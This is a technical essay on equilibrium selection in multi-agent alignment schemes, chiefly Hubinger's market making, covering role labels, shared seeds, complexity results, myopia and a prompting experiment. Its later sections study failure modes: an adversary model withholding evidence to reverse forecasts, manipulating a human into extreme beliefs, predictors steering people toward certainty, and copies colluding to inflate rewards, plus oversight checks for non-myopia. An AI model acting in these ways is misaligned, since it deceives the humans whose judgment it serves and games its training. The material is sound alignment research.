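Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, tested a temporary change to the learning rule. Ordinary policy gradient treats the other agents as fixed, while under the modified rule each agent also takes into account how its behaviour will affect what the others learn next. From a grid of 441 starting points in a stag hunt, ordinary training reached the cooperative equilibrium 27.0% of the time and the modified rule 42.6%. The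 extra term can change where training converges, so the researchers recommend switching it off once the agents are in the cooperative equilibrium's basin of attraction. Results with neural networks were noisier.

This probably wouldn't help copies with a common payoff. A stag hunter gains whenever the partner becomes more likely to hunt stags, so it benefits from influencing what the partner learns. But at the random equilibrium of the format game, neither helper gains from a small change in the other's behaviour, because the other would already have made any change that raised their common payoff. Adding a one-step version of the correction to gradient ascent still leaves the boundary at an average starting probability of 3/8.

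### Role labels

Without labels, gradient ascent in the taxi game converges to a coin toss from any starting point. With labels, the taxis' policies can diverge until they earn 2, and the starting point determines which taxi goes home.

If both taxis start at exactly the same probability and receive exactly the same updates, their probabilities stay equal and they end at the coin toss. In practice, sampling noise or slightly different responses to "taxi 1" and "taxi 2" would separate the probabilities. A limited network might respond so similarly to both labels that this takes a long time.

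Labels help less in the format game. They let each helper have its own probability, which raises the chance of reaching full reports from 62.5% to 71.9% if the two starting probabilities are independent. But a pretrained model that seldom writes full reports as helper 1 will probably seldom write them as helper 2, and then the labels hardly change the odds.

Labelled copies can also fail when a designer combines copies from separate training runs. If taxi 1 learned to go home and taxi 2 to go to work in one run, and they learned the reverse in another, then taxi 1 from the first run and taxi 2 from the second will both go home. The new pair earns 1, while each original pair earned 2. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* recommends testing agents from independent runs together, which is called cross-play. Iterated amplification normally takes its helpers from the same run, so the risk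 is greatest when someone replaces a helper with another model.

### A shared random seed

Sharing a random number is another way to coordinate copies. Suppose the seed says "full" with probability $c$ and "short" otherwise, and both helpers obey. Their formats always match, so the expected payoff is

$$10c + 6(1-c) = 6 + 4c.$$

At $c = 3/8$ this is 7.5, twice what the helpers earn when they randomise independently with the same probability.

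Fox and colleagues describe two ways to model who controls the seed. In a mixed policy, one agent owns the decisions and also chooses the distribution of the seed. The agent draws the seed once at the start, and the result fixes what it will do at every decision. In a correlated equilibrium, the distribution is fixed and a mediator uses the draw to recommend a policy to each player. The players can disobey, but none expects to gain by doing so. These models correspond closely to representing a tree of copies as one agent and as a team, respectively.

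For one agent, the seed removes the bad basin. The payoff $6 + 4c$ has a slope of 4 everywhere, so training that adjusts $c$ moves towards full reports from any start. The seed does not remove any equilibria for a team. A helper who receives the signal "short" expects the other to write a short report and does best to write one too, so a seed that always gives "short" is a correlated equilibrium worth 6. The format game has correlated equilibria worth anything from 3.75 to 10, so there are more candidates than the Nash equilibria alone.

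The outcome also depends on whether each player learns the whole random draw (public recommendations) or only its own part (private recommendations). In a game of chicken in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, private recommendations raise the players' total payoff to 10.5, while no Nash equilibrium gives more than 9.33. In a common-interest game, correlation can't beat the team optimum, because it only averages the payoffs in the table. But private recommendations let identical taxis reach that optimum. If the seed sends one taxi home and the other to work, and both comply, the payoff is always 2. The recommendations act as labels that tell the taxis apart, which a single public coin toss can't do.

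In a tree of copies, the top copy can take the place of the seed by writing the same format into both questions it sends to its helpers. If the helpers already follow instructions, only the top copy has to learn which format is better. If they have to learn what the instruction means, each possible instruction creates its own format game, and training can get stuck in each one. When the copies have to coordinate on more than a format, the method's mixed policy can also need exponentially more parameters than a policy that chooses independently at each decision.

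### Updating several copies together

Changing one copy at a time can't move two helpers from short reports to full ones, but changing both at once may also fail. Suppose the first helper writes a full report and the second a short one, and each then switches to the best response to what the other just did. They swap formats and still mismatch. If they keep updating simultaneously, they swap forever and get no reward.

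Taking turns solves this, and the order determines which equilibrium the helpers reach. If the helper with the short report moves first, it switches to a full report and the payoff is 10. If the helper with the full report moves first, it switches to a short report and the payoff is 6. A designer who updates the helpers in turn is therefore choosing an equilibrium, perhaps without realising it.

Simultaneous updates are especially risky when the best shared rule is random. Suppose two taxis are tossing coins and a tiny error in their rewards makes the home group look slightly better to both. Each one's best response is to go home, but if both do so at once, the payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. Emmons and colleagues made a negligibly small, worst-case change to the payoffs in random games with unstable optima, then let every player switch to a best response at once. The average loss was between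 56% and 90%, depending on the size of the game. Gradient training takes smaller steps, so these figures apply more to large uncoordinated updates than to ordinary training.

Coordinated updates are safer. The designer can propose one joint change, such as telling both helpers to write in full, run the whole tree, and keep the change only if the final answer improves.

Random exploration can sometimes find the joint change. In log-linear learning, one player at a time reconsiders and chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the player's payoff and a smaller $\beta$ means more noise. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* shows that in a stag hunt, players with little noise spend nearly all their time hunting hares, even though hunting stags together has a higher payoff. But the helpers have a common payoff, so in the long run the probability of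 each pair of formats is proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is that common payoff, and full reports are the most likely.

This can take a long time. With $\beta = 0.5$, helpers who start with short reports need about 43 revisions on average to reach full ones, and in the long run they both write full reports 87% of the time. With less noise, at $\beta = 2$, the long-run figure rises to 99.97%, but reaching full reports takes about 325,000 revisions, because one helper first has to make a choice that looks very bad. A sensible schedule would start with a lot of noise and reduce it gradually.

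### Do equilibrium refinements remove short reports?

Game theorists have stricter definitions that rule out some Nash equilibria, and Hammond and colleagues adapted two of them to influence diagrams. A subgame is a part of the diagram that the players can solve without knowing the decision rules outside it. A profile is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In one of the paper's examples, two competing taxis choose between an expensive hotel and a cheap one, and the second taxi sees where the first has stopped. The game has three Nash equilibria in which neither taxi randomises. Two of them depend on the second taxi planning a choice it would regret if it had to carry it out, so only the third is subgame perfect.

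In the format game, each helper must know the other's rule to choose a format. No smaller subgame contains only one helper's decision, so subgame perfection rules out none of the three equilibria.

The other refinement allows for mistakes. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in games where every player has to choose every action with some small probability. Suppose the second helper means to write a short report but writes a full one with probability $\varepsilon$. The first helper then expects $6(1-\varepsilon)$ from a short report and $10\varepsilon$ from a full one, so the short one is better as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 3/8. If the second helper means to write a full report instead, a full report is the first helper's better choice as long as the probability of a mistake is below 5/8. Two short reports and two full reports are both strict equilibria,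 meaning that a helper who changes alone does worse, and strict equilibria are always trembling-hand perfect. The random equilibrium is also trembling-hand perfect, since the helpers already choose both formats.

Trembles, or small chances that players make mistakes, can remove an equilibrium when a player would lose nothing by leaving it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two governments whose security agencies can attack each other's computers. In one equilibrium both governments attack, and in the other neither does. Attacking is never worse than holding back and is sometimes better, so only mutual attack survives, even though it damages both sides. Testing for robustness to mistakes therefore can't be relied on to pick the better outcome.

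Subgame perfection does rule out some equilibria if the top copy also makes a decision. So far, the top copy has compared mismatched reports badly, for a payoff of 0. Suppose it could instead trim the full report and make a short comparison, for a payoff of 6 with nothing deducted for trimming. Two short reports, with a top copy that would mishandle a mismatch, are still a Nash equilibrium because the mismatch never happens. But if the reports contain everything the top copy needs, its decision is a subgame, and subgame perfection requires it to trim. A helper can then switch to a full report without losing anything, and gains if there is any chance that the other does the same. Two short reports still pass both tests, because the top copy can make mistakes too. If it mishandles a mismatch more than about two thirds as often as a helper writes a full report by accident, the other helper does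 better by keeping its report short.

Trimming helps training more, because the shared rule then earns $6 + 4p^2$, which has a positive slope at every starting point except $p = 0$. But the top copy learns to trim only if it sees mismatched reports, and helpers who have settled on one format never send any. The designer therefore has to include mismatched reports in the top copy's training.

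## How does market making work, and what equilibrium does it aim at?

Restarts, role labels and shared seeds leave the copies with the same goal. Market making adds a model that is rewarded for changing the answer. Hubinger proposed it in *AI safety via market making* (2020) as a variation on debate. In debate (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models take turns arguing against each other, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. In market making, one model, M, forecasts what a human will finally believe, and a second, the adversary Adv, looks for arguments that would change the forecast. Adv has no fixed side, so it can argue for "yes" in one round and "no" in the next.

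### The algorithm and its losses

Given a yes-or-no question $Q_0$, M forecasts the probability that the human will answer yes at the end of the procedure below.

1. M reads $Q_t$ and gives a forecast, $p_t$.
2. Adv reads $Q_t$, asks M anything it likes, and writes an argument, $x_t$.
3. The system adds $x_t$ to the transcript to make $Q_{t+1}$, and M forecasts again. This repeats until the forecast stops changing or the rounds run out.
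4. The human reads the question and all the arguments and gives a final probability, $p^*$.

Training then tries to reduce two losses at each step:

$$L_{M,t} = -p^*\log p_t - (1-p^*)\log(1-p_t), \qquad L_{\mathrm{Adv},t} = -\,|p_{t+1} - p_t|.$$

M's loss is lowest when $p_t = p^*$. Adv's loss is lowest when its argument moves the forecast as far as possible in either direction. No forecast follows the last argument, so the designer either uses $p^*$ in place of the missing forecast or runs M once more.

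Suppose the question is whether the city should build the first transit design. M starts at 0.60, and the human settles on 0.80 after three arguments. The numbers are invented.

| Adv's argument | Forecast before | Forecast after | Adv's reward | M's loss on the forecast before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody has tested the ground under half the route** | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| **A tunnel next to the route found firm ground** | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.03 |
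| **The second design would close the main street for a year** | 0.75 | 0.80 (the human's answer) | 0.05 | 0.51 |

M made its worst forecast, 0.30, by treating the point about untested ground as final when Adv was about to earn a larger reward by answering it. M's target in every round is the human's final belief, so it should learn to discount an argument that has a good reply. Its lowest possible loss here is 0.50, which it reaches by forecasting 0.80 every time, and Adv then earns nothing.

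After training, the designers keep M and discard Adv. A user asks M the question and takes its first forecast, without showing it any arguments. Hubinger doubted that Adv would be useful for anything besides training M, since M keeps learning whatever Adv has found and the arguments that earn a reward keep changing.

For questions with more than two answers, M gives a probability distribution over everything the human might write. If the human writes $A$, M's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to $A$. Adv's reward becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(M(Q_{t+1})\,\|\,M(Q_t))$, which measures how badly the old forecast predicts the new one. This reward is larger when Adv moves M away from a confident forecast. On a yes-or-no question, moving M from 0.50 to 0.60 gives a reward of about 0.02, while moving it from 0.01 to 0.11 gives about 0.17, although the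 two moves are equally large under the first formula.

### A price that no argument would move

The name comes from prediction markets. In such a market, a "yes" share pays \$1 if some event happens, and its price, $p$, serves as an estimate of the event's probability. A "no" share costs $1-p$. Hubinger imagines a trader who can act on the event itself. If action $a$ changes the probability to $p_a$, a trader with a small budget $B$ can expect to get back

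$$B\cdot\max\left(\frac{p_a}{p},\ \frac{1-p_a}{1-p}\right).$$

At a price of 0.60, a trader with \$60 can buy 150 "no" shares at 40 cents each. If the trader then pushes the probability down to 0.30, those shares are worth \$105 on average. If the trader instead spends the \$60 on 100 "yes" shares and pushes the probability up to 0.80, they are worth \$80 on average. A trader who can't change the probability expects only the original \$60. So if traders who can change it are present and the price still doesn't move, the price should already account for everything they could do.

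Now let the event be that the human ends up answering yes, and let the actions be arguments. M sets the price and Adv is the trader. The equilibrium Hubinger wants is one where, for every argument $x$ that Adv could add,

$$M(Q_0 \text{ with } x) = M(Q_0) = p^*.$$

M's first forecast is then what the human would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments, even though nobody has presented them. Hubinger calls this a reflective equilibrium of the human's beliefs. He expected it to be similar to the result of a good debate but somewhat better, because in a debate the human hears only the best cases for two positions. The human's beliefs at this equilibrium may still be false, even if no argument would change them.

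Economists normally consider this influence a market defect. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two traders, Alice and Bob, who bet on a vote in which they also take part. If Bob trades, his vote depends on how Alice traded rather than on what he privately knows. The final price can therefore forecast the vote well but be a poor guide to the facts behind it. Market making intentionally has the same limitation, since M forecasts a belief rather than the merits of a transit design.

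The stopping rule also affects what M learns to forecast. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that if training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, M forecasts the human's opinion at that point, which could be close to arbitrary on a hard question. The commenter's example was asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger intended training to stop when the forecast converges, but said nobody could tell what M would do with a question that takes longer to converge than any in its training.

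The idea of paying for changes of mind is older than market making. In Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*, an employer hires an expert who knows a lot of evidence but can't be trusted to show all of it. The employer pays the expert each time the expert changes the employer's mind within a set period. The expert should leave the employer with the right conclusion, whatever order the evidence comes in, because otherwise the expert could earn one more payment by revealing the rest.

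*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example that shows why later rounds matter. An event has a probability of 10%. A claim raises it to 40%, and a piece of context then lowers it to 20%. If the buyer pays once, based on how valuable the information first looks, a seller who knows both facts does best to reveal the claim and hide the context. In market making, Adv would also start with the claim, for a reward of 0.30, but it would earn another 0.20 in the next round by supplying the context. An M trained on such cases will predict 20% as soon as it is given the claim.

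### The players and their payoffs

| | What it sees | What it produces | Payoff in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | The question and the arguments so far | A forecast each round | Higher when the forecast is close to the human's final belief |
| **Adv** | The same, plus M's answers to any question it asks | An argument each round | How far the next forecast moves |
| **Human** | The question and all the arguments | A final belief | None |

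In an influence diagram, M and Adv would each have one decision node per round, and the human's final belief would be a chance node, like the user's guess in the 2019 diagram of amplification. M and Adv each use a single decision rule for all rounds, but neither is absent-minded, because the transcript gets longer with each argument and shows which round it is.

Unlike copies trained on outcome reward, M and Adv have different payoffs. At the intended equilibrium, M does as well as it can and Adv gets nothing. But unlike debate, the game isn't zero-sum. If Adv moves M's prediction from 0.60 to 0.80 and the human ends at 0.80, both gain, because Adv earns 0.20 and M's loss falls from 0.59 to 0.50. Since the models don't share a payoff, they have no team optimum to compare an equilibrium with. How good the equilibrium is depends on the quality of the human's settled belief, and neither model's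 payoff includes that quality.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh generalise market making in a way that makes it more like a team. A chain of copies of one model, all with the same information, take turns telling an evaluator something that bears on a decision, until a copy expects to gain nothing by adding more. The evaluator then uses everything it has heard to estimate how much each addition improved the decision, subtracts a penalty for making the addition, and rewards the copy that made it with the difference. In equilibrium, the first copy offers something that no later copy would gain by adding to, and the others stay silent. The best information can still go unrevealed if a rebuttal to it carries a small penalty and the reply to that rebuttal carries too large a one.

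These payments differ from copy to copy, but they add up to something like a common payoff. Each copy's contribution is measured from the decision the previous copy left, so the intermediate terms cancel and the total is the overall improvement minus the costs. Adv's rewards don't cancel. In the transit example, it earned a total of 0.80 for moving the forecast from 0.60 to 0.80, because it was also rewarded for moving it down to 0.30 and back up. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that a fixed number of copies could still collude to raise their total. To prevent this, they rely on the possibility that one more copy could join.

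### Quoting M inside an argument

In the first version of the algorithm, Adv saw only M's current forecast. After an exchange with Rohin Shah about how much market making could achieve, Hubinger let Adv question M freely. Shah had asked how market making would find the sum of $N$ numbers if the human could add only two at a time. In debate, debaters who disagree about a total must also disagree about one half of the list, then about half of that half, so a dispute over 1,000 numbers comes down to a single number in about ten steps. In market making, the human has no opposing debater to rely on and no reason to believe what Adv says about half the list, so Adv would have to take the human through 999 additions.

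Hubinger's answer was to let Adv quote M's forecasts. Suppose the human accepts only two kinds of argument.

- For a list with one number, the sum is that number.
- For a longer list, the sum is $z$, because M's most likely answer for the first half is $x$, its most likely answer for the second half is $y$, and $x + y = z$.

M is unexploitable if Adv has no argument that would change M's forecast. The claim is that an unexploitable M gives the right sum for every list, without needing more than one argument.

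The proof is by induction on the length of the list. If the list has one number, the only argument the human will accept gives the right answer, so M must already forecast it. Suppose M is right about every list with fewer than $n$ numbers. Both halves of a list of $n$ numbers are shorter, so $x$ and $y$ are correct. The human can check that they add up to $z$, which makes $z$ the correct sum, and will accept no other argument. M must therefore forecast $z$, because otherwise Adv could earn a reward by quoting the two halves.

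Suppose M is asked to add the list 12, 7, 30, 5 and answers 60. Adv asks M for the sum of each half, gets 19 and 35, and points out that these add up to 54. The human answers 54, and training pushes M away from 60. If M had instead said 20 for the first half, Adv could have exposed that mistake when "What is 12 + 7?" came up as a separate question.

This is the tree of copies again, except that Adv picks the subquestions. The adding now happens during training, where M has to be right about 1,999 different lists before it can be trusted on one list of 1,000 numbers. Another commenter under the post worried about what happens when M is only mostly right. If M makes a new mistake on 1% of lists, and every mistake carries up to the longer lists that depend on it, M gets a list of eight numbers right about 86% of the time but a list of 1,000 right only about twice in a billion tries.

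Shah's main reservation was that the human has to trust forecasts they can't check. Many forecasts will be garbage early in training, and Adv can quote those to the human as easily as correct ones. The induction also works only if each quoted question is smaller than the last, and market making can end up with the same circular answers as HCH on questions outside arithmetic.

### What the complexity results assume

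*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extended the sum argument to much harder problems. Complexity theorists group problems into classes by how much time or memory a computer needs as the question gets longer. Irving and colleagues had used these classes to compare debate with direct judging, modeling the human as a polynomial-time algorithm. They found that debate with optimal play reaches PSPACE, while direct judging reaches only NP.

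*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* also lets the human consult the model during training. A proposal reaches a class if, for every problem in it, the human has some strategy under which any optimal model answers correctly. The table includes Hubinger's improvement from a week later, which raised weak HCH from PSPACE to EXP.

| Proposal | Class it reaches | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
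| **Imitating the human directly** | P | Solvable in polynomial time |
| **Debate** | PSPACE | Solvable with a polynomial amount of memory |
| **Amplification with weak HCH, market making without pointers** | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| **Debate with cross-examination** | NEXP | Solutions can take exponential time to check |
| **Amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers** | R | Every yes-or-no problem that some program always settles, however long it takes |

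The proof for R follows the same pattern as the proof for the sum. The human can check one step of a program, and accepts an argument that this step leads from the present state to a new one and that M forecasts "yes" from the new state. By induction on the number of steps remaining, an unexploitable M must forecast the program's real answer. Pointers are necessary because the program's memory may grow too large for the human to read.

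Without pointers, the human asks about one small piece of the computation at a time, such as which symbol is in position $j$ after step $i$. Both $i$ and $j$ have to be short enough to write down. The method reaches exponential time because these numbers stay short even when the computation is very long. Nobody could carry out $2^{100}$ steps, but the number of the last step has only 31 digits.

Market making and amplification reach the same complexity class as each other in both forms. In these proofs, the additional computational power comes from pointers and from letting the human consult the model, and the adversary adds none. Shah thought that if Adv couldn't quote M, market making would correspond only to NP, because Adv would have to present a complete proof that the human could check line by line.

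All the results are lower bounds, and all assume optimal play. The human would trust M's answer because M is optimal, without being able to verify it. As Hubinger notes, debate only reaches NP if it is limited to what the human can verify. One commenter argued that since nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, nobody can build the optimal models either, so a safety argument about optimal models doesn't apply to the ones we train. Another replied that the complexity classes are an analogy, since people can solve small cases of very hard problems but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is easy by the standards of complexity theory. On that view, the results are worth having because they describe the target of training. They are weak evidence about any particular trained model, since they don't cover one that is slightly wrong.

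### Why the scheme needs per-step myopia

A model is per-step myopic if it optimises only the loss of its current step. It is per-episode myopic if it optimises its total loss over one episode, here all the rounds on one question, and ignores later episodes. A debater has to plan its later statements, so it can be per-episode myopic but not per-step myopic. Market making is stricter and requires both models to be per-step myopic.

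To see why Adv needs to be myopic, suppose M's prediction starts at 0.50. All the evidence together would move it to 0.90, while a one-sided selection would move it to 0.30. A myopic Adv presents everything, earns 0.40 and has nothing left to add. An Adv that plans ahead presents the one-sided selection first, for 0.20, and then the rest, for 0.60. It earns twice as much by misleading M for a round. This works until M learns to predict the reversal.

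Christiano had given up on Grace's scheme over a related problem, that a liar who plans ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more payments. Hubinger raises the same worry about Adv, but his losses seem to remove the gain from simple splitting. Moving M from 0.50 to 0.90 in four equal steps earns 0.40, the same as moving it in one step. With the divergence reward, the four steps earn only 0.10 in total, compared with 0.37 for one step. The danger is that Adv could hold evidence back to reverse the forecast later.

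Traders in ordinary prediction markets face similar choices. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, proved that strategic traders rush to reveal what they know if their pieces of information are substitutes, meaning roughly that each is worth less once the others are known. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a glance at the clouds are substitutes. If the pieces are complements, like temperature and dew point, which predict rain much better together, traders delay as long as they can. Assuming that traders are myopic removes the reason to delay. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) defines such traders as maximising their expected payoff for the current round, and under the usual scoring rules they report what they believe.

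M has its own incentive to plan ahead, because its forecasts can influence the belief it is forecasting. Adv chooses arguments in response to M's forecasts and may quote those forecasts to the human. If the human ends at 0.80, M's loss can't go below 0.50, but if the human ends at 0.99, the loss can fall to 0.06. If M optimized for later steps, it would do better by steering people towards certainty. The same incentive could lead to vague answers in iterated amplification. The more recent design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) avoids this incentive with a similar rule, which forbids any training signal that rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions.

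Training on per-step losses removes one incentive to plan ahead but doesn't guarantee a myopic model. Hubinger therefore adds an oversight term to each loss. A human who can consult M estimates the probability that M, or Adv, is being non-myopic, and training pushes that estimate down. Since the human relies on M, M also has to be trained on plenty of questions about oversight. Hubinger thought per-step myopia would be easier to check than per-episode myopia, because the overseer only has to notice that a model is planning across steps, not work out whether the planning stops at the end of the episode. That sounds right, but he also said it was still pretty unknown whether the checks would work.

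By myopia he meant both that Adv has a short horizon and that it chooses the best argument against M as it is now, without considering how its own habits have shaped what M learned to expect. A causal decision theorist would reason this way, and the existence of the intended equilibrium depends on Adv doing so.

### An experiment with prompts and no training

Holmes built a toy version without the reinforcement learning in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), and showed that open-weight language models could play both roles. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues ran a much larger test, also without training, in *From Competition to Coordination* (2025). One model played both roles. As market maker, it gave a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. As trader, it wrote a one-sentence argument to move that number as far as possible. The roles alternated until the market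 maker had given ten judgments or its last three numbers were within 0.2 of one another.

The researchers tested 16 models on five sets of two-choice questions and compared the accuracy of each model's first and final judgments. The table shows the average change for each model family, in percentage points.

| Question set | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
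| **TruthfulQA:** common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| **Scruples:** everyday dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| **CommonsenseQA 2.0:** general knowledge | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| **ETHICS:** common-sense morality | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| **ETHICS:** justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

(For GPT on justice, the paper gives an average of −1.00, which doesn't match its figures for the five models.) Results varied widely around the averages. Qwen3 14B gained 20 points on justice and Llama 70B gained 17 on TruthfulQA, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, including four of the five for gpt-oss-120b. Mid-sized models tended to gain most. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate sometimes improved accuracy more, relative to its own starting point.

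Like Hubinger's Adv, the traders try to move the current forecast as far as they can in a single step. They do this because they are prompted to, and the prompt also forbids making up information, a restriction that Adv's loss doesn't contain. They can't ask the market maker about other questions, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to the recursive argument about sums. The market maker differs from M because it gives its own opinion on the question. There is no human whose final belief it has to forecast, and no loss for getting that belief wrong.

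The stopping rule is also loose. It counts forecasts of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 as an equilibrium, even though the answer changed from no to yes. The baseline is a single answer, so some of the gain may come from having up to ten attempts rather than from the arguments.

Hubinger's training is supposed to make M's first forecast as good as its last, so that Adv can be discarded. A successful M therefore wouldn't show these gains, and the table measures how far apart the two forecasts still are. No published experiment seems to have trained M and Adv on the losses he proposed.

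## Does an adversary remove the bad equilibria?

An adversary can earn a reward by exposing errors that imitators have no incentive to correct. In Shah's loop, three copies answer 150 to "What is 100 + 100?", and under imitation none of them gains by answering 200. Suppose instead that M forecasts 150. Adv can count out the sum, and if the human agrees, the forecast moves by 50 and Adv earns a reward.

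An adversary could also help when the two helpers have settled on short reports. Suppose that, after reading two short reports, M forecasts a 0.70 probability that the human will prefer the first transit design, and that two full reports would lower the human's probability of preferring it to 0.40. Adv can put both full reports into one argument and earn 0.30, making in a single move a change that neither helper could make alone. With enough training, M should forecast 0.40 from the start.

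Both examples assume that Adv earns most by giving the human true and relevant information, and that the human's belief does not change afterward. Commenters on *AI safety via market making* found cases where these assumptions fail.

### Counting coins one at a time

Shah imagined a row of coins that M and Adv can see in full, while the human can look at only one coin at a time. The human estimates the number of heads by adding the heads they have seen to half the number of coins they haven't seen. Suppose there are 1,000 coins, 520 are heads, and Adv can make ten arguments. The human's estimate starts at 500.

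Adv earns more by revealing nearly useless facts than by letting M reach the truth. If M forecasts 520 immediately, as the designers would like, Adv earns nothing. Suppose Adv instead reveals one random coin per round. Each coin moves the human's answer by 0.5, up for heads and down for tails, and moves M's forecast by about as much, so Adv earns about 5 over the ten rounds. M's best first forecast is then about 500.2, because that is where the human's answer will end up on average.

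Shah expected trouble even with enough rounds to reveal every coin, because Adv could sometimes say nothing and leave M unsure how much the human would learn. Hubinger replied that such an Adv isn't myopic in his sense, because it doesn't treat M as fixed. When Shah asked how to train a myopic Adv, Hubinger suggested the oversight checks in his proposal and an ordinary policy-gradient method, which at least doesn't push against this kind of myopia. Shah guessed that M still wouldn't learn to report the truth, even with unlimited data and model capacity, but he thought iterated amplification probably would converge to the truth on this problem.

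A version with one coin and one argument suggests that both had a point. The coin is heads, and the human ends at 1 if Adv reveals it and at 0.5 if Adv says nothing. If M forecasts 1, revealing the coin earns Adv nothing, but staying silent earns 0.5. If M forecasts 0.5, revealing it earns 0.5. The only equilibrium is for Adv to reveal the coin half the time and for M to forecast

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.75.$$

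M is then only 75% confident about a coin it can see. This happens even though Adv treats M as fixed, so myopia alone doesn't solve Shah's problem.

Extra rounds help, however. If there are two rounds and Adv is silent in the first, the second is the same as the one-round game, in which M forecasts 0.75. M's first forecast is therefore halfway between 1 and 0.75, or 0.875. Each further round halves the error, and with ten rounds the first forecast is above 0.999.

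Ten rounds don't help with 1,000 coins, because the human can learn about at most ten of them. Adv would have to quote M's forecasts for parts of the row, as in Hubinger's argument about sums, and the human would have to trust those forecasts.

### Can Adv argue any answer away?

Shah also doubted that the human's belief would settle. An equilibrium in which nobody randomises can't exist if, whatever the human's answer, even a true one, Adv can say something that changes it. Suppose a list of 100 numbers adds up to about 1,000. Adv picks two of the largest numbers, 20 and 30, but says that it picked them at random and so expects a total of 2,500. If this shifts the human even slightly, Adv has a reason to say it.

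Hubinger answered that M would learn to discount an argument if a later one undoes its effect. He also proposed cross-examination, in which every argument comes with a copy of Adv saved when it wrote the argument. In the next round, Adv can question this copy or inspect its internal workings, and earn a reward by showing that the sample wasn't random.

As Shah pointed out, this works only if enough rounds remain for the exposure. The last argument is never cross-examined. If there is always one more argument for changing sides, the human's final answer depends mostly on where the exchange stops. On a yes-or-no question, M's best forecast might then be close to 50%, which would at least indicate that the method had failed.

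In a worse case, imagined by one commenter, the first message pushes the human to an extreme answer and persuades them to read nothing further. Later arguments then have no effect, so M's forecasts stop changing and training treats the question as settled. The commenter added that debate has the same weakness. In market making, the user of the finished system would get the manipulated answer from M without seeing the message that produced it.

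Manipulation can also be subtler. Hubinger accepted that some false arguments might convince people more than any true one, even after they had heard every reply. M would then correctly predict the false belief and Adv could get no further reward, so the outcome would be stable but wrong. An adversary could make this more likely, because Adv searches through everything it could say for whatever changes people's minds most, while a helper that imitates Hugh writes what Hugh would write.

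### Answers that support each other

Once Adv can quote M, wrong answers can also support one another. In Shah's example, M thinks that 8 − 5 is 2 and that 2 + 5 is 8. Adv can defend the first answer by quoting the second, and the second by quoting the first. (Shah asked readers to imagine much longer equations, where the human can check the algebra but not the totals.)

Suppose training corrects only the first answer, to 3. Adv can quote M's answer to "2 + 5" and argue that 8 − 5 must be 2. If the human accepts this, Adv earns a reward for bringing the mistake back. If training corrects only the second answer, to 7, Adv can bring back 8 in the same way. As with two short reports, both answers have to change together, but here Adv can also earn a reward by undoing a correction to only one of them.

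Adv could escape the bad equilibrium with an argument that doesn't depend on the other wrong answer, such as counting down from 8, or quoting M's answer to "3 + 5" if M gets that right. One commenter thought that correct answers would spread from easy questions to hard ones, provided the human found simple arguments more convincing. For example, if M correctly adds up all but the last number on a list to get 143, and the last number is 12, then 155 is easy to defend as the total. Shah agreed that this could work for arithmetic but, as with HCH, doubted that it would work for messier questions.

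Circular arguments are easier to catch in debate, because the transcript follows a chain of claims down from the original question. If one debater supports 8 − 5 = 2 with 2 + 5 = 8, and then supports 2 + 5 = 8 with 8 − 5 = 2, the other can point out the circle. In market making, each half of the circle may come up as a separate question, and the human may never see them together. Shah counted this as a reason to worry less about circles in debate than in market making or amplification, though he thought those methods had other advantages.

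The honest debater can't show a circle that is longer than the transcript. Another commenter suggested making debaters give up some of their score each time they take a disputed claim down another level. Suppose the honest debater says that 8 − 5 is 3, the other says 2, and the judge doesn't trust either answer yet. The honest debater can give up some score to keep going down until the claim reaches something the judge can check, and then win. A debater with only a circular argument never reaches anything the judge can check, however often they go down a level. The same rule deals with chains that go on forever without repeating. If neither debater has an argument that reaches something the judge can check, the result is a draw.

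### Two copies and a saboteur

A team of copies can also face an adversary. In a common-interest game, the best joint plan is always an equilibrium, so the good outcome was an equilibrium in every drawing of the format game. With an opponent, whether an equilibrium exists can depend on how the game is drawn.

The matching-pennies game that Fox and colleagues use for forgetful Bob, who loses if his two moves differ, illustrates this. We can treat the two moves as the choices of two copies. Suppose a saboteur hides a bug in one of two files, and finding it takes two copies working on the same file. The copies win if they both check the file with the bug. Let $p$ and $q$ be their probabilities of checking file 1, and let $b$ be the probability that the bug is there. They win with probability

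$$W = b\,pq + (1-b)(1-p)(1-q).$$

If the copies are separate players, there are three equilibria. In the first, both copies always check file 1 and the saboteur always uses file 2. The copies never win, and neither can change that by switching to file 2, because it would be there alone. The second is the same with the files swapped. In the third, everyone chooses a file at random with equal probability, and the copies win 1/4 of the time. A copy can't improve on that alone, because whichever file it picks, its partner and the bug are both there only 1/4 of the time.

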